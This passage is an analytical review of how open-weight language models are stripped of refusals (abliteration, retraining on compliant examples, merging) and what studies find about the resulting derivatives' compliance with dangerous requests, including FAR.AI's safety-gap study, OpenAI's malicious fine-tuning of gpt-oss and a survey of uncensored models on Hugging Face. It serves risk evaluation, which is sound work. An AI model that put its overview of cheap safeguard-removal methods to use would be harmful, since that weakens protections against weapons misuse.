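Developers might be able to make refusals harder to remove by training models on extended refusals. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), models trained this way still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after researchers removed a single refusal direction, whereas the refusal rates of ordinary versions fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. The attack also reduced the hardened models' general usefulness more than that of ordinary versions, which would make a stripped variant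 less attractive. Truong's *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) tested a different defence, meant to hide the refusal direction. It improved refusal scores after abliteration by only 2.16 points in one model and 14.70 in another. These results concern abliteration and do not establish that the models would resist retraining.

### How derivatives come to refuse less

Abliteration is only one of the ways in which a derivative can come to refuse less:

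- **Weight editing**, as in abliteration, is cheap. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5.
- **Retraining on compliant examples** teaches a model to answer requests it used to refuse. It can leave general ability almost unchanged, but it can also add knowledge if the examples contain any.
- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more related models. The result may refuse less if one of them already did.
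- **Harmless fine-tuning** can weaken refusals by accident, so the result does not count as an uncensored model.

If a retrained model gives better answers about pathogens than the official release, retraining may have reduced refusals, added knowledge or both. Weight editing without retraining is therefore a better test of which answers refusal training was suppressing.

### Removing the knowledge itself

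Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. This limits what a model learns, whereas refusal training changes how it uses what it has learned. Suppose one model is trained on material explaining how a toxin works and then trained to refuse questions about it, while another is trained without that material. Both may fail to give a useful answer when tested as published. Once someone removes the refusals, the first can use what it learned. The second may answer just as readily, but its answer is more likely to be vague or wrong.

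Suppressing the refusal signal cannot add facts that a model never learned. Someone would have to find the missing material, then train the model on it or supply it in the prompt.

A model trained on filtered data may still work out some of the missing facts from related science, and a filter broad enough to prevent this also removes knowledge that students and researchers need. Filters can also miss material, as OpenAI's may have done with gpt-oss. Refusal training then protects the knowledge left in the weights, but only while the refusals remain in place.

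## How do community-made derivatives behave when tested?

Community-made uncensored models answer most harmful requests, though many still refuse some. The evidence covers only a few of the models in circulation, and nearly all of it concerns harmful requests in general. Researchers have also measured these models' willingness to answer far more often than the accuracy of their answers.

### Twenty modified models

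*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) compared 20 modified models with five official releases. The modified models came from a search that found 8,608 Hugging Face repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". A script selected models that could run on local hardware and appeared to have been altered to refuse less, favouring larger models and recent releases within each model family. The 20 models cover several families but are not a random sample. At least half derive from Qwen models, and none has fewer than 14 billion parameters.

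Each model received 50 requests. DeepSeek R1 wrote an initial pool of requests, which Sokhansanj edited by hand. Sokhansanj avoided well-known safety tests in case the makers of uncensored models had trained on them. The requests covered fraud, hacking, discrimination, disinformation and breaches of European or Chinese rules. Nearly half concerned matters that China regulates, such as political speech. One was for instructions on making an illegal drug, and none concerned biological or chemical weapons.

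GPT-5 graded the answers using categories that included refusal, diversion to a safer topic, partial compliance, full compliance, errors and nonsense. Sokhansanj counted partial and full compliance as compliance, and everything else as non-compliance.

The choice of grader could have changed the results considerably. Sokhansanj labelled 300 responses by hand and checked how often five language models agreed with those labels on whether the response complied. GPT-5 agreed 99.7% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 94.3% and Llama 3.3 70B only 68.3%. Only one person wrote the labels, so the check shows that GPT-5 grades much as Sokhansanj does, but a second person might have judged some responses differently.

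On average, the official releases complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified models with 80.0%. The modified models still refused or diverted about one request in six, and another 3.2% of their responses were errors or nonsense. Their compliance rates had a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, and the most compliant model answered almost every request in full.

The five official releases did not include the originals of most of the 20 modified models, so the gap of about 61 points is not quite a before-and-after measurement. Among the official releases, a small DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four complied with 18% or less. The DeepSeek model's uncensored derivative complied more often but ranked in the bottom half of the modified models for compliance, so a permissive official release does not necessarily lead to an especially permissive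 derivative.

Sokhansanj's scoring rule was also looser than BioTIER's because it counted even vague answers as compliance. Scoring the same responses by BioTIER's rule would probably have given a figure below 80.0%.

The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, posted a month before the journal version, gave averages of 18.8% and 74.1%. The journal figures are the ones to cite, but the change of about six points from 74.1% to 80.0% is a reason not to treat the later figure as precise. In January 2026 the journal also published a two-page notice by Sokhansanj about the article. Anyone relying on the exact numbers should check that notice.

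### Differences between topics and methods

The modified models became more permissive on some topics than on others. Average compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from about zero to more than 75%. Compliance rose least for requests for biased or discriminatory content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who make uncensored models may care less about removing refusals of such requests.

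The method of modification seemed to matter too. The most compliant model was a merge, and it refused less than one of the uncensored models that went into it. Several other highly compliant models combined abliteration with further training. This fits the evidence that a single edit leaves some refusals in place, but the models also had different sources and makers, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of any method.

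Model size made little difference to willingness to answer. A model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones, and a quantised copy at about 5 bits per parameter ranked second. Sokhansanj attributes this to the technique and training data, which seem to matter more than size. The test covered only models with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the finding does not extend to the smaller models that run on an ordinary laptop or to the largest open-weight models. It also concerns only willingness, and a small model may know much less biology than a large one that answers just as often.

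### The counter-terrorism pilot

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, reported a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The pilot covered nearly 2,500 graded responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Every request was a single text message, with no jailbreak or follow-up. The requests covered 26 of the 152 types of misuse the organisation had identified. Each came in three versions, one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no stated purpose and one that presented the user as a researcher.

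Two of the 27 models were versions that third parties had modified to reduce refusals and uploaded to mainstream download sites. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. Across all 27 models, 57% of the responses were full refusals, and another 15% warned the user about the request but then supplied the content.

Across all the models, average compliance was 17% when the user declared a harmful aim and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. The stated purpose cannot have affected the build that complied with every request, so a person using that build would not need to invent a cover story.

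These results support the view that some community-made builds refuse almost nothing. They are not enough to estimate a compliance rate for dangerous biology, partly because they cover only two builds. Tech Against Terrorism included these builds as a worst case, so they may be more permissive than most. Sokhansanj's 20 models varied enough that any two could have misrepresented the rest.

A model's overall rate also depends heavily on how many requests come from each subject area. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. The figures of 89% and 100% combine all the areas, so the first could be higher or lower than the rate for biology.

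Small numbers add to the uncertainty. If the 2,500 responses were spread evenly, each model gave about 92, and only some of those could have concerned biology. Suppose a build answers all *n* biology requests in a test. The lowest true compliance rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a build complies with all ten requests in a test, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its compliance rate is 74%. With 100 requests, the bound is 97%. A build with a perfect score on ten biology questions could therefore still refuse a quarter of such questions.

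Measuring how much the alteration changed the models' behavior requires comparing the two figures with results from the standard versions of the same models, which Tech Against Terrorism also tested.

The pilot's graders compared the answers with what a competent person could find through web searches, and checked accuracy for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive material. On these subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond publicly available information, and nine gave at least one answer that was accurate and detailed enough to act on. However, this category combines biology with explosives, and the totals don't show whether the stripped builds gave better or worse answers than the standard models.

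### Do the answers get worse?

Sokhansanj concludes from the low rate of errors and nonsense that people can remove a model's safeguards without making it less capable. The evidence for this is weak, because a fluent answer can be wrong and the 50 requests included no questions with known correct answers.

An independent tester examined quality more directly, using an abliterated derivative of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The derivative had about 216,000 downloads, and its publisher described the method used to make it as crude. The tester gave both the derivative and the official Qwen release two multiple-choice tests: TruthfulQA, which covers common falsehoods, and MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects.

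| Test | Official release | Abliterated derivative |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 84.44% | 83.78% |
| MMLU, science, technology and mathematics | 84.59% | 83.98% |
| MMLU, humanities | 78.47% | 77.05% |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | 40.27% | 34.52% |
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | 58.25% | 51.39% |

The derivative scored less than one point below the official release on MMLU overall, which may be noise. The loss on TruthfulQA was clearer. On the version with one true answer per question, the derivative got 282 of 817 questions right, compared with 329 for the official release. The tester scored the probability that each model gave to the listed answers, so neither model could refuse, and a change in refusals cannot directly explain the difference.

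The drop on TruthfulQA was also larger than the 1.0 to 3.5 points that Arditi and colleagues found when they edited models themselves. This may be because a crude edit does more damage than a careful one, but the models also differed. The tester proposes applying the original method to the same Qwen model, which would show how much of the damage comes from abliteration itself and how much from poor execution.

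The nearly unchanged science score suggests that this derivative keeps most of its factual knowledge, while the TruthfulQA result suggests that it may repeat more falsehoods. Neither test focused on hazardous subjects or required a long technical answer, where small errors can accumulate. The results also cover only one derivative, and other community-made models may have lost more or less.

### Changes in confidence and tone

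Fafuła's share-price experiment also used derivatives in circulation, one of a Gemma model and one of a Qwen model, both abliterated by the same publisher. The abliterated models predicted rises more often than their official releases did. Each model had to give a prediction, a confidence level and one sentence arguing against its own decision.

In those sentences, both derivatives used fewer words that express uncertainty. The rate fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words for Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 for Qwen. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 for Gemma but rose by 0.109 for Qwen. The publisher's treatment thus had different side effects on the two models, and testing one derivative would not have revealed what happened to the other.

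Some of the more practical changes also affected only one model. The official Qwen release gave its prediction a one-week horizon about 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for its derivative. When required to name an event that would change its prediction, the Gemma derivative included a concrete price or level in 85% of cases, down from 95% for the official release.

None of the four models predicted prices better than chance, so the experiment shows a change in judgement but does not measure lost knowledge. The increase in optimism is the firmest result because Fafuła registered this hypothesis in advance and found the effect in both rising and falling markets. The findings on wording were exploratory. All of them come from one task, in Polish, with the models playing one role. If uncensored models also express less doubt when they answer biology questions, users may find it harder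 to recognise wrong answers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Some extremism researchers have also noticed a change in tone. In WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Samuel Hunter of the counterterrorism research centre NCITE describes abliterated models that cheerfully encourage a user who proposes an attack. This is an observation about some models, not a measurement. Refusal tests would not detect this encouragement, because they would record a flat answer and an enthusiastic one as the same compliance.

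### Differences outside the weights

The files that come with a derivative can also change how it behaves. One such file is the chat template, which arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the text the model reads. The Gemma derivative came with an outdated template that garbled the system prompt in Fafuła's first run, so Fafuła discarded those results and repeated the run with the official template.

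An earlier pilot had also gone wrong, because it compared official and abliterated models that had been quantised with different software. The abliterated model appeared to express much less doubt than the official one. With unquantised models, the Gemma derivative instead reported slightly lower confidence than its source, so part of the apparent effect of abliteration probably came from quantisation.

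Evaluators should use the same template and numerical precision for both versions if they want to find out what abliteration does. If they want to know what an ordinary user gets, they should run the derivative as people download it, including any such faults. The two approaches can give different compliance rates for the same weights.

### What the label "uncensored" covers

A publisher can call a model uncensored without testing it, and researchers often have to rely on that description. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, assembled a reference set of 1,218 such models by checking their publishers' descriptions. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which often describes a model meant for fiction and need not imply any change to its refusals.

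Models labeled "uncensored" or "abliterated" can still refuse many requests. In Sokhansanj's test, the derivatives of DeepSeek models complied with only 50% of the requests unrelated to European or Chinese rules. This figure is rough because it comes from two models and about a dozen requests, but it is far below the near-100% rate an evaluator might assume from the label. The official release of DeepSeek-V3.1 is highly permissive even though it has no such label.

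Fafuła checked the labels using six sensitive requests. The official releases refused all or nearly all of them, and the derivatives refused between 0% and 17%. Fafuła treats this as confirmation that the files were correctly labeled, not as an estimate of refusal rates. Six requests can show that a derivative labeled uncensored still refuses most requests, but they are too few to distinguish a 5% refusal rate from a 20% one.

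### No expert biology test

No published study appears to have run an expert-written biological refusal test on community-made derivatives. BioTIER would be suitable because it has enough high-risk requests to measure a low refusal rate fairly precisely. Marshall and colleagues also labelled each request by theme, type of biological agent and apparent user skill, which could show whether the requests a derivative still refuses are concentrated on particular dangers.

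The way evaluators access models may help explain the gap. Weidener and colleagues accessed some of their models through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. Evaluators who test only models on such services will rarely encounter a derivative. To include one, they have to download the weights and run them, which takes more work and, for the largest models, expensive hardware.

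Marshall and colleagues intend AI developers to use BioTIER before releasing a model. Most accounts that publish uncensored models seem to belong to individuals or small teams, who have little reason to measure how well their models refuse. Independent evaluators therefore have to do this testing.

The evidence for chemistry is even weaker. Only one request in Sokhansanj's set, the one about an illegal drug, called for chemical instructions. Each of the 20 modified models answered it once, and nobody graded whether the chemistry was right.

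## What do tests show when evaluators remove the safeguards themselves?

Evaluators who remove a model's safeguards themselves can test the same model before and after, which is seldom possible with community derivatives. In the best-documented study of this kind, weight editing made all six models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters answer at least 98% of the dangerous biology and chemistry requests. Their scores on related knowledge questions hardly changed.

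### The Safety Gap study

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published this study in July 2025. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, wanted to estimate how much accurate help a model would give with dangerous requests once its refusals were gone. The direct way would be to ask realistic hazardous questions and grade the replies against experts' answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one would be a security risk. They therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied the results:

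effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is this product for the stripped variant minus the same product for the official release.

The researchers measured accuracy on the multiple-choice WMDP questions. They counted the option a model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so refusals could not lower the score. They measured the compliance rate on a separate set of openly dangerous questions, 283 about biological weapons and 312 about chemical weapons. One language model wrote these questions, a second removed any it classified as safe, and a third graded whether each reply complied.

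The study covered six Llama 3 models from Meta and five Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers removed the safeguards from most of them in two ways, by editing the weights and by retraining on a few dozen examples of compliant answers. They used only retraining on the largest Llama model because they could not make a good edited version of it.

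The table gives the biology results for ten of the eleven models. The stripped variant is the edited one for every model except Llama 3.1 405B. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, with each gap rounded after subtraction.

| Model | Accuracy, official → stripped | Compliance, official → stripped | Effective dangerous capability, official → stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
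| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% → 56% | 2% → 67% | 0.01 → 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% → 66% | 3% → 85% | 0.02 → 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 74% | 0% → 98% | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% → 82% | 39% → 100% | 0.32 → 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 99% | 0.15 → 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (retrained) | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% → 65% | 75% → 92% | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.10 |
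| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% → 74% | 43% → 99% | 0.32 → 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% → 81% | 20% → 100% | 0.16 → 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 98% | 0.18 → 0.82 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues summarize the Llama results as a rise in compliance from under 5% for most official releases to as much as 95% without safeguards. The first figure holds for four of the six Llama models but for none of the Qwen models, whose official releases answered between 20% and 75% of the biology requests. The 95% maximum is slightly too low, since several edited models answered almost every request.

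Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points in any of these ten models. The refusal training had evidently affected the models' responses without removing their knowledge, as expected from the research on refusal directions.

The chemistry results follow the same pattern. Llama 3.3 70B got 65% of the chemistry questions right both before and after editing, while its compliance rate rose from 21% to 99%. The edit removed refusals equally well in both subjects, but the model knew less about chemistry, so its safety gap was 0.51 in chemistry, compared with 0.66 in biology.

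The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, was an exception. The researchers could not find a suitable refusal direction in it, and retraining it on compliant answers lowered its compliance with biology requests from 74% to 51% and its accuracy from 51% to 45%. An evaluator who relied on that one attempt would have concluded that the official release was more dangerous than the retrained version.

### Retraining and the quality of answers

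The researchers also gave each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the replies. Editing made little difference to most scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 93% as published and 92% after editing, but only 70% after retraining on compliant answers. Retraining lowered scores less in larger models. The 405-billion-parameter Llama fell from 97% to 92%.

Multiple-choice accuracy did not reflect this damage. The retrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 73% on the WMDP biology questions, the same as the official release, though its written answers had become clearly worse. Effective dangerous capability does not account for writing quality, so it probably overrates retrained variants relative to edited ones. Trivia is also an easy test, because an edited model can name the right Shakespeare play and still have changed in other ways, such as the shift in judgement that Fafuła found.

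Retraining on harmless examples also removed refusals. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 exchanges in which every answer was safe and many were refusals. The published version of Llama 3.1 8B answered almost none of the biology requests. After this training it answered 86%, compared with 73% after training on compliant answers. A company that adapts a model for its own customers could therefore remove most of the model's refusals without noticing.

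### Why the gap grows with capability

If stripping leaves accuracy unchanged, the formula simplifies:

safety gap = accuracy × (compliance when stripped − compliance as published)

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.85 and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95%, the figure rises to about 0.81. A weaker model with an accuracy of 0.55 and the same compliance rates goes from about 0.03 to about 0.52. The official releases look almost equally safe even though the two models differ by nearly 0.3 once their refusals are removed.

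As models learn more, a refusal test becomes less informative about what their weights can do once the safeguards are removed. Strict refusal training keeps the harmful help a model gives close to zero however much it knows, but the help it gives after refusals are removed grows with its knowledge.

The published results fit this explanation only roughly. The effective dangerous capability of the edited Llama models rose from 0.38 at 1 billion parameters to just over 0.8 at 70 billion. But the gap between edited and official models was widest at 8 billion, because the official 70-billion-parameter releases answered a fair share of the requests. Among the Qwen models, the gap widened with size mainly because the larger official releases refused more often. Between the 1.5-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, accuracy rose from 67% to 84%, while the share of requests the official models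 answered fell from 75% to 21%.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the gap before training. They cite evidence that it widens with scale when advising on model size and how much to invest in safety training. The recommendation is sensible, but two model families are weak evidence for a general relationship with scale. Dombrowski and colleagues themselves say that more families would have to show the pattern.

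A small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the smallest gap in the table because its official release already answered three-quarters of the biology requests. GLM-5.2 would also show a small gap on the dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, since the published model reportedly refused none of them.

### Where the product misleads

Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model is as accurate on the dangerous requests it answers as on the knowledge questions. That assumption could fail even if both rates came from the same questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and is willing to answer 50. The product, 0.30, implies 30 correct answers. The actual number could be as low as 10, if the model knows the answers to all 50 questions it refuses, or as high as 50, if it answers only questions it knows.

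This problem is less serious for two reasons. First, Epifantsev and colleagues found that two small models, when tested in multiple choice, did about as well on questions they had refused in open form as on the others. Second, when a model answers nearly every question, the product must be close to the actual number of correct answers. If the model in the example answered 95 questions, it would get between 55 and 60 right, and the product implies 57.

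A harder problem is that accuracy was measured on WMDP, whose questions are harmless enough to publish, while compliance was measured on questions that ask for help with weapons. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the dangerous questions are harder, multiplying the two rates overstates what a stripped variant can do. If the model with an accuracy of 0.85 on WMDP got only 30% of the dangerous questions right, its true score at a 95% compliance rate would be about 0.29, not 0.81.

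Guessing inflates the figure as well. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that knows nothing but answers everything would score 0.25. One way to correct for this is to rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

The correction lowers an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.55 to 0.40. Multiplying by a compliance rate of 95% gives the stronger model a score of 0.76 and the weaker one 0.38. The stronger model's score is now twice the weaker one's, up from about one and a half times before the correction. The uncorrected product of accuracy and compliance rate therefore overstates the danger from weak models and understates how much the danger grows with knowledge.

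Newer models also do not score much higher on the biology questions than Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are now about two years old. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% and gpt-oss-120b 86.3%, against 85% for Llama 3.1 405B in the FAR.AI study. The two studies may have scored answers differently, so small differences mean little. But if most strong models score around 85%, the product can no longer distinguish between them by their knowledge of biology, and its differences come almost entirely from compliance. Chemistry leaves somewhat more room for improvement, with scores of 76.5% for Llama 4 Maverick and 73.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

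### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI went further than FAR.AI by trying to make its model better at biology as well as more willing to answer. Wallace and colleagues called this approach malicious fine-tuning and applied it to a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. They published the results in August 2025, the month the company released gpt-oss.

The evaluators first produced a version of the model that complied with unsafe requests of all kinds. Its refusal rate was close to zero, and it kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. This extends FAR.AI's main finding to a newer model that reasons before it answers, although GPQA covers general science, not hazardous biology.

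The evaluators then trained the model further on biological tasks and on using a web browser. They measured the outcome with four main tests, in which the model had to find errors in laboratory protocols, troubleshoot failed experiments, answer questions that depend on specialists' unwritten knowledge, and write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.

The main closed model used for comparison was a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals. The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which the researchers did not retrain. When these models refused questions in the long-answer test, the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers.

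The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on unwritten knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. It usually scored highest among the open-weight models, often by a small margin. It roughly equalled Kimi K2 on unwritten knowledge, slightly outscored DeepSeek R1-0528 on protocol errors, and did not differ statistically from any of the three rivals on the long answers. It led clearly only in troubleshooting, where the official release also led. It remained below the human expert baseline in protocol debugging, even after training aimed at that weakness.

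SecureBio ran four further biology tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals, which let the model use what it already knew, and to the browser, which let it look up the rest. The official release had refused to answer the long-answer test, so the improvement there reflects both the removal of refusals and any skill the training added.

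The researchers deliberately gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so they underestimated what a determined user could get from the other open-weight models. This makes their claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available more convincing, but it also means the study did not establish a worst case for open-weight models as a group.

### How the result informed the release

OpenAI classifies a model as "High" risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level, and the altered gpt-oss performed no better than o3 overall. OpenAI had also found that, on most tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as, or better than, the official gpt-oss without a browser. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights, though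 their study was only one part of the company's risk assessment.

Both comparisons date from August 2025. OpenAI had released o3 that April, and it is now far behind the leading models. A developer who found today that a stripped variant only matched o3 would learn little about how the variant compares with current systems. The threshold for High capability in biology was also close. OpenAI had already begun treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in that field in July 2025.

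Wallace and colleagues recognise a further weakness in comparing each new model with those already available. If every release adds only slightly to the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any single one appearing to matter. They recommend considering absolute risk as well, and expect that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

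Their attempt may also have fallen short of what an attacker could achieve, because they had limited biological training material and used fairly simple tools. They did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining, though they thought doing so might have improved the model further.

### Tests of newer models

Thinking Machines, a US AI company, released its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a test similar to the first part of OpenAI's. The company retrained Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then ran both on its tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It reports that the retrained models provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

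This is a partial replication at best, because the company gives no scores, refusal rates or separate results for biology and chemistry. It also appears to base its use of "uplift" on tests of the models alone, without a trial in which people used them to attempt a task. "No new uplift" is also a relative claim, so Inkling with its safeguards removed could be highly knowledgeable and still add little to what other models already offer. In Reflection AI's tests, a model listed as Inkling 1T got 55.5% of virology questions right, second among thirteen open-weight models, while human experts scored 21.1%.

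Reflection AI's own report gives detailed biological and chemical scores for Beam and twelve rivals, but its sections on those subjects describe no tests of versions with their safeguards removed. The models without such tests include Kimi K3 and the older Kimi K2.6, both from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored highest in molecular biology, with 59.3% against an expert reference of 33%, and on advanced research problems, with 47.9% against 14%. It also answered 77% of the WMDP chemistry questions correctly. Both Kimi models scored 50.5% in virology.

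Neither Kimi model refused more than 35.9% of BioTIER's high-risk requests, so removing their refusals could raise compliance by no more than about 36 percentage points. These figures don't show whether the additional answers would be accurate, because the knowledge tests used different questions.

The amount of refusal there is to remove depends on the form of the task. Beam refused 64.6% of the BioTIER requests, which are single questions. But it never refused when Reflection AI tested whether it could act as an agent and alter DNA sequences to get past the screening used by synthesis companies. Its average score on that task, 27.9% against 46.2% for Kimi K3, therefore reflected limited skill rather than refusal. A safety gap measured with direct questions may be much larger than the gap on longer technical tasks, where the official release already complies.

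Before 2025, developers seem to have done little testing of their models with the safeguards removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any. Tse and colleagues now call for developers to simulate such tampering before every frontier open-weight release. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have shown that this is feasible, though neither has published enough detail for outsiders to calculate a safety gap for biology.

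### Does filtering leave less to reveal?

In FAR.AI's formula, refusal training lowers the compliance rate, while filtering the training data is meant to lower accuracy. If filtering reduced a model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 0.85 to 0.30, a version with its refusals removed that answered 95% of requests would have an effective dangerous capability of only about 0.29. Most of that would come from guessing, and correcting for it lowers the figure to about 0.06.

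Some experiments suggest that filtering pretraining data can work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that removing text related to biological hazards before pretraining made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous capabilities later as adding safeguards after pretraining did. The filtered models withstood training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, with no loss of general ability. This test was harsher than removing refusals because attackers tried to teach the models the missing material. A filtered model whose refusals are removed only by weight editing should therefore produce even less information about biological hazards.

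The gpt-oss result was less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous text and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, the closed model Wallace and colleagues compared it with. They had trained both models on the same examples to stop them refusing, so differences in willingness to answer should not have hidden a difference in knowledge.

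These findings are compatible because halving the data still leaves a model many chances to learn the same fact, whereas the successful experiment tried to remove the subject altogether. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but say precise comparisons are hard because developers often don't disclose how much they removed. They also note that the filter in the successful experiment used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but discarded many harmless documents. It is still unknown whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, would need stricter filters.

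Thinking Machines argues that much of biology consists of specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, that a model learns from specific documents. If so, developers could withhold those documents and leave the model's general reasoning intact. The company accepts that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing knowledge for itself. The successful experiments do not settle whether models much more capable than those tested could do so.

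Filtering dangerous data out of training also seems less reliable for specialised biology models, which learn from biological data such as genetic sequences. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a CITP Blog post from Princeton University's technology policy centre, describes how further training, or probing a model's internal representations, can bypass this filtering. Results from language models therefore cannot be assumed to apply to biology models.

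Developers can instead try to make a finished model forget hazardous material, which is called unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide the knowledge without removing it, and that researchers have recovered it by training models on as few as ten unrelated examples. An evaluator who only removes the refusals could miss this hidden knowledge and so understate the safety gap.

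Tse and colleagues point out that even a well-filtered model can use hazardous text that a retrieval system or another tool supplies. A stripped variant tested without a browser may appear to have very little hazardous knowledge, yet still be able to explain and combine documents that its user has found. Evaluators would have to test the variant both with and without such tools to learn how much protection the filtering provides.

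## How many derivatives exist, how soon do they appear and how often are they downloaded?

By early March 2026, researchers had found about 3,500 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and more than twice as many compressed copies of them. Recorded downloads total tens of millions, but downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the models. Seventeen days after a developer announced one very large model, a start-up was selling access to an uncensored version of it.

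### The 10a Labs survey

The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, September 2026), a survey of repositories published on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. A repository is a page that holds a model's files, and several repositories can hold the same weights.

The researchers searched the site's listings for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones. Of these, 43 strongly suggested an uncensored model and 12 did so only in some contexts. They also collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates into categories and rejected 30.3% as irrelevant, leaving 12,360 repositories.

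| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets linked to removing safeguards | 178 |

An original here is a model whose safety behaviour someone has intentionally changed by editing the weights, retraining or a related method. A compressed copy repackages an original without changing its refusal behaviour.

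Each original had about 2.4 copies on average, but the copies were unevenly spread. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that account, the average falls to about 1.9, and many originals probably have no copies.

At least 1,055 accounts made originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. The largest made 2,905 of them (36%) and takes requests from the public. Another of the three has converted more than 26,000 models, of which only about 6% are uncensored. Some of the copying therefore seems to come from accounts that convert models in bulk and have no particular interest in refusals.

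Classification is the weakest part of the survey. GPT-5 sorted each of the 12,360 repositories once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The survey also missed other download sites, private repositories and uncensored models that its search terms did not match. The researchers did not test whether the models they counted still refuse requests.

### The effect of automation

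Removing refusals used to require some knowledge of a model's internals. In November 2025 a free tool reduced the work to a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October and 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. People published an average of 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and 338 a month in the four and a half months after. More than two-fifths of the originals in the survey therefore date from those last four and a half months.

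The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for a little over half of the new originals. Around 150 a month were made by other or unidentified methods, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of these may have come from the tool, since 21% of all originals had no indication of how they were made. The earlier average also includes the start of 2024, when production may have been much lower than just before the tool appeared.

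Automation also brought in more people. The number of accounts that had made an original rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. One account used the tool on models from 72 families in 79 days.

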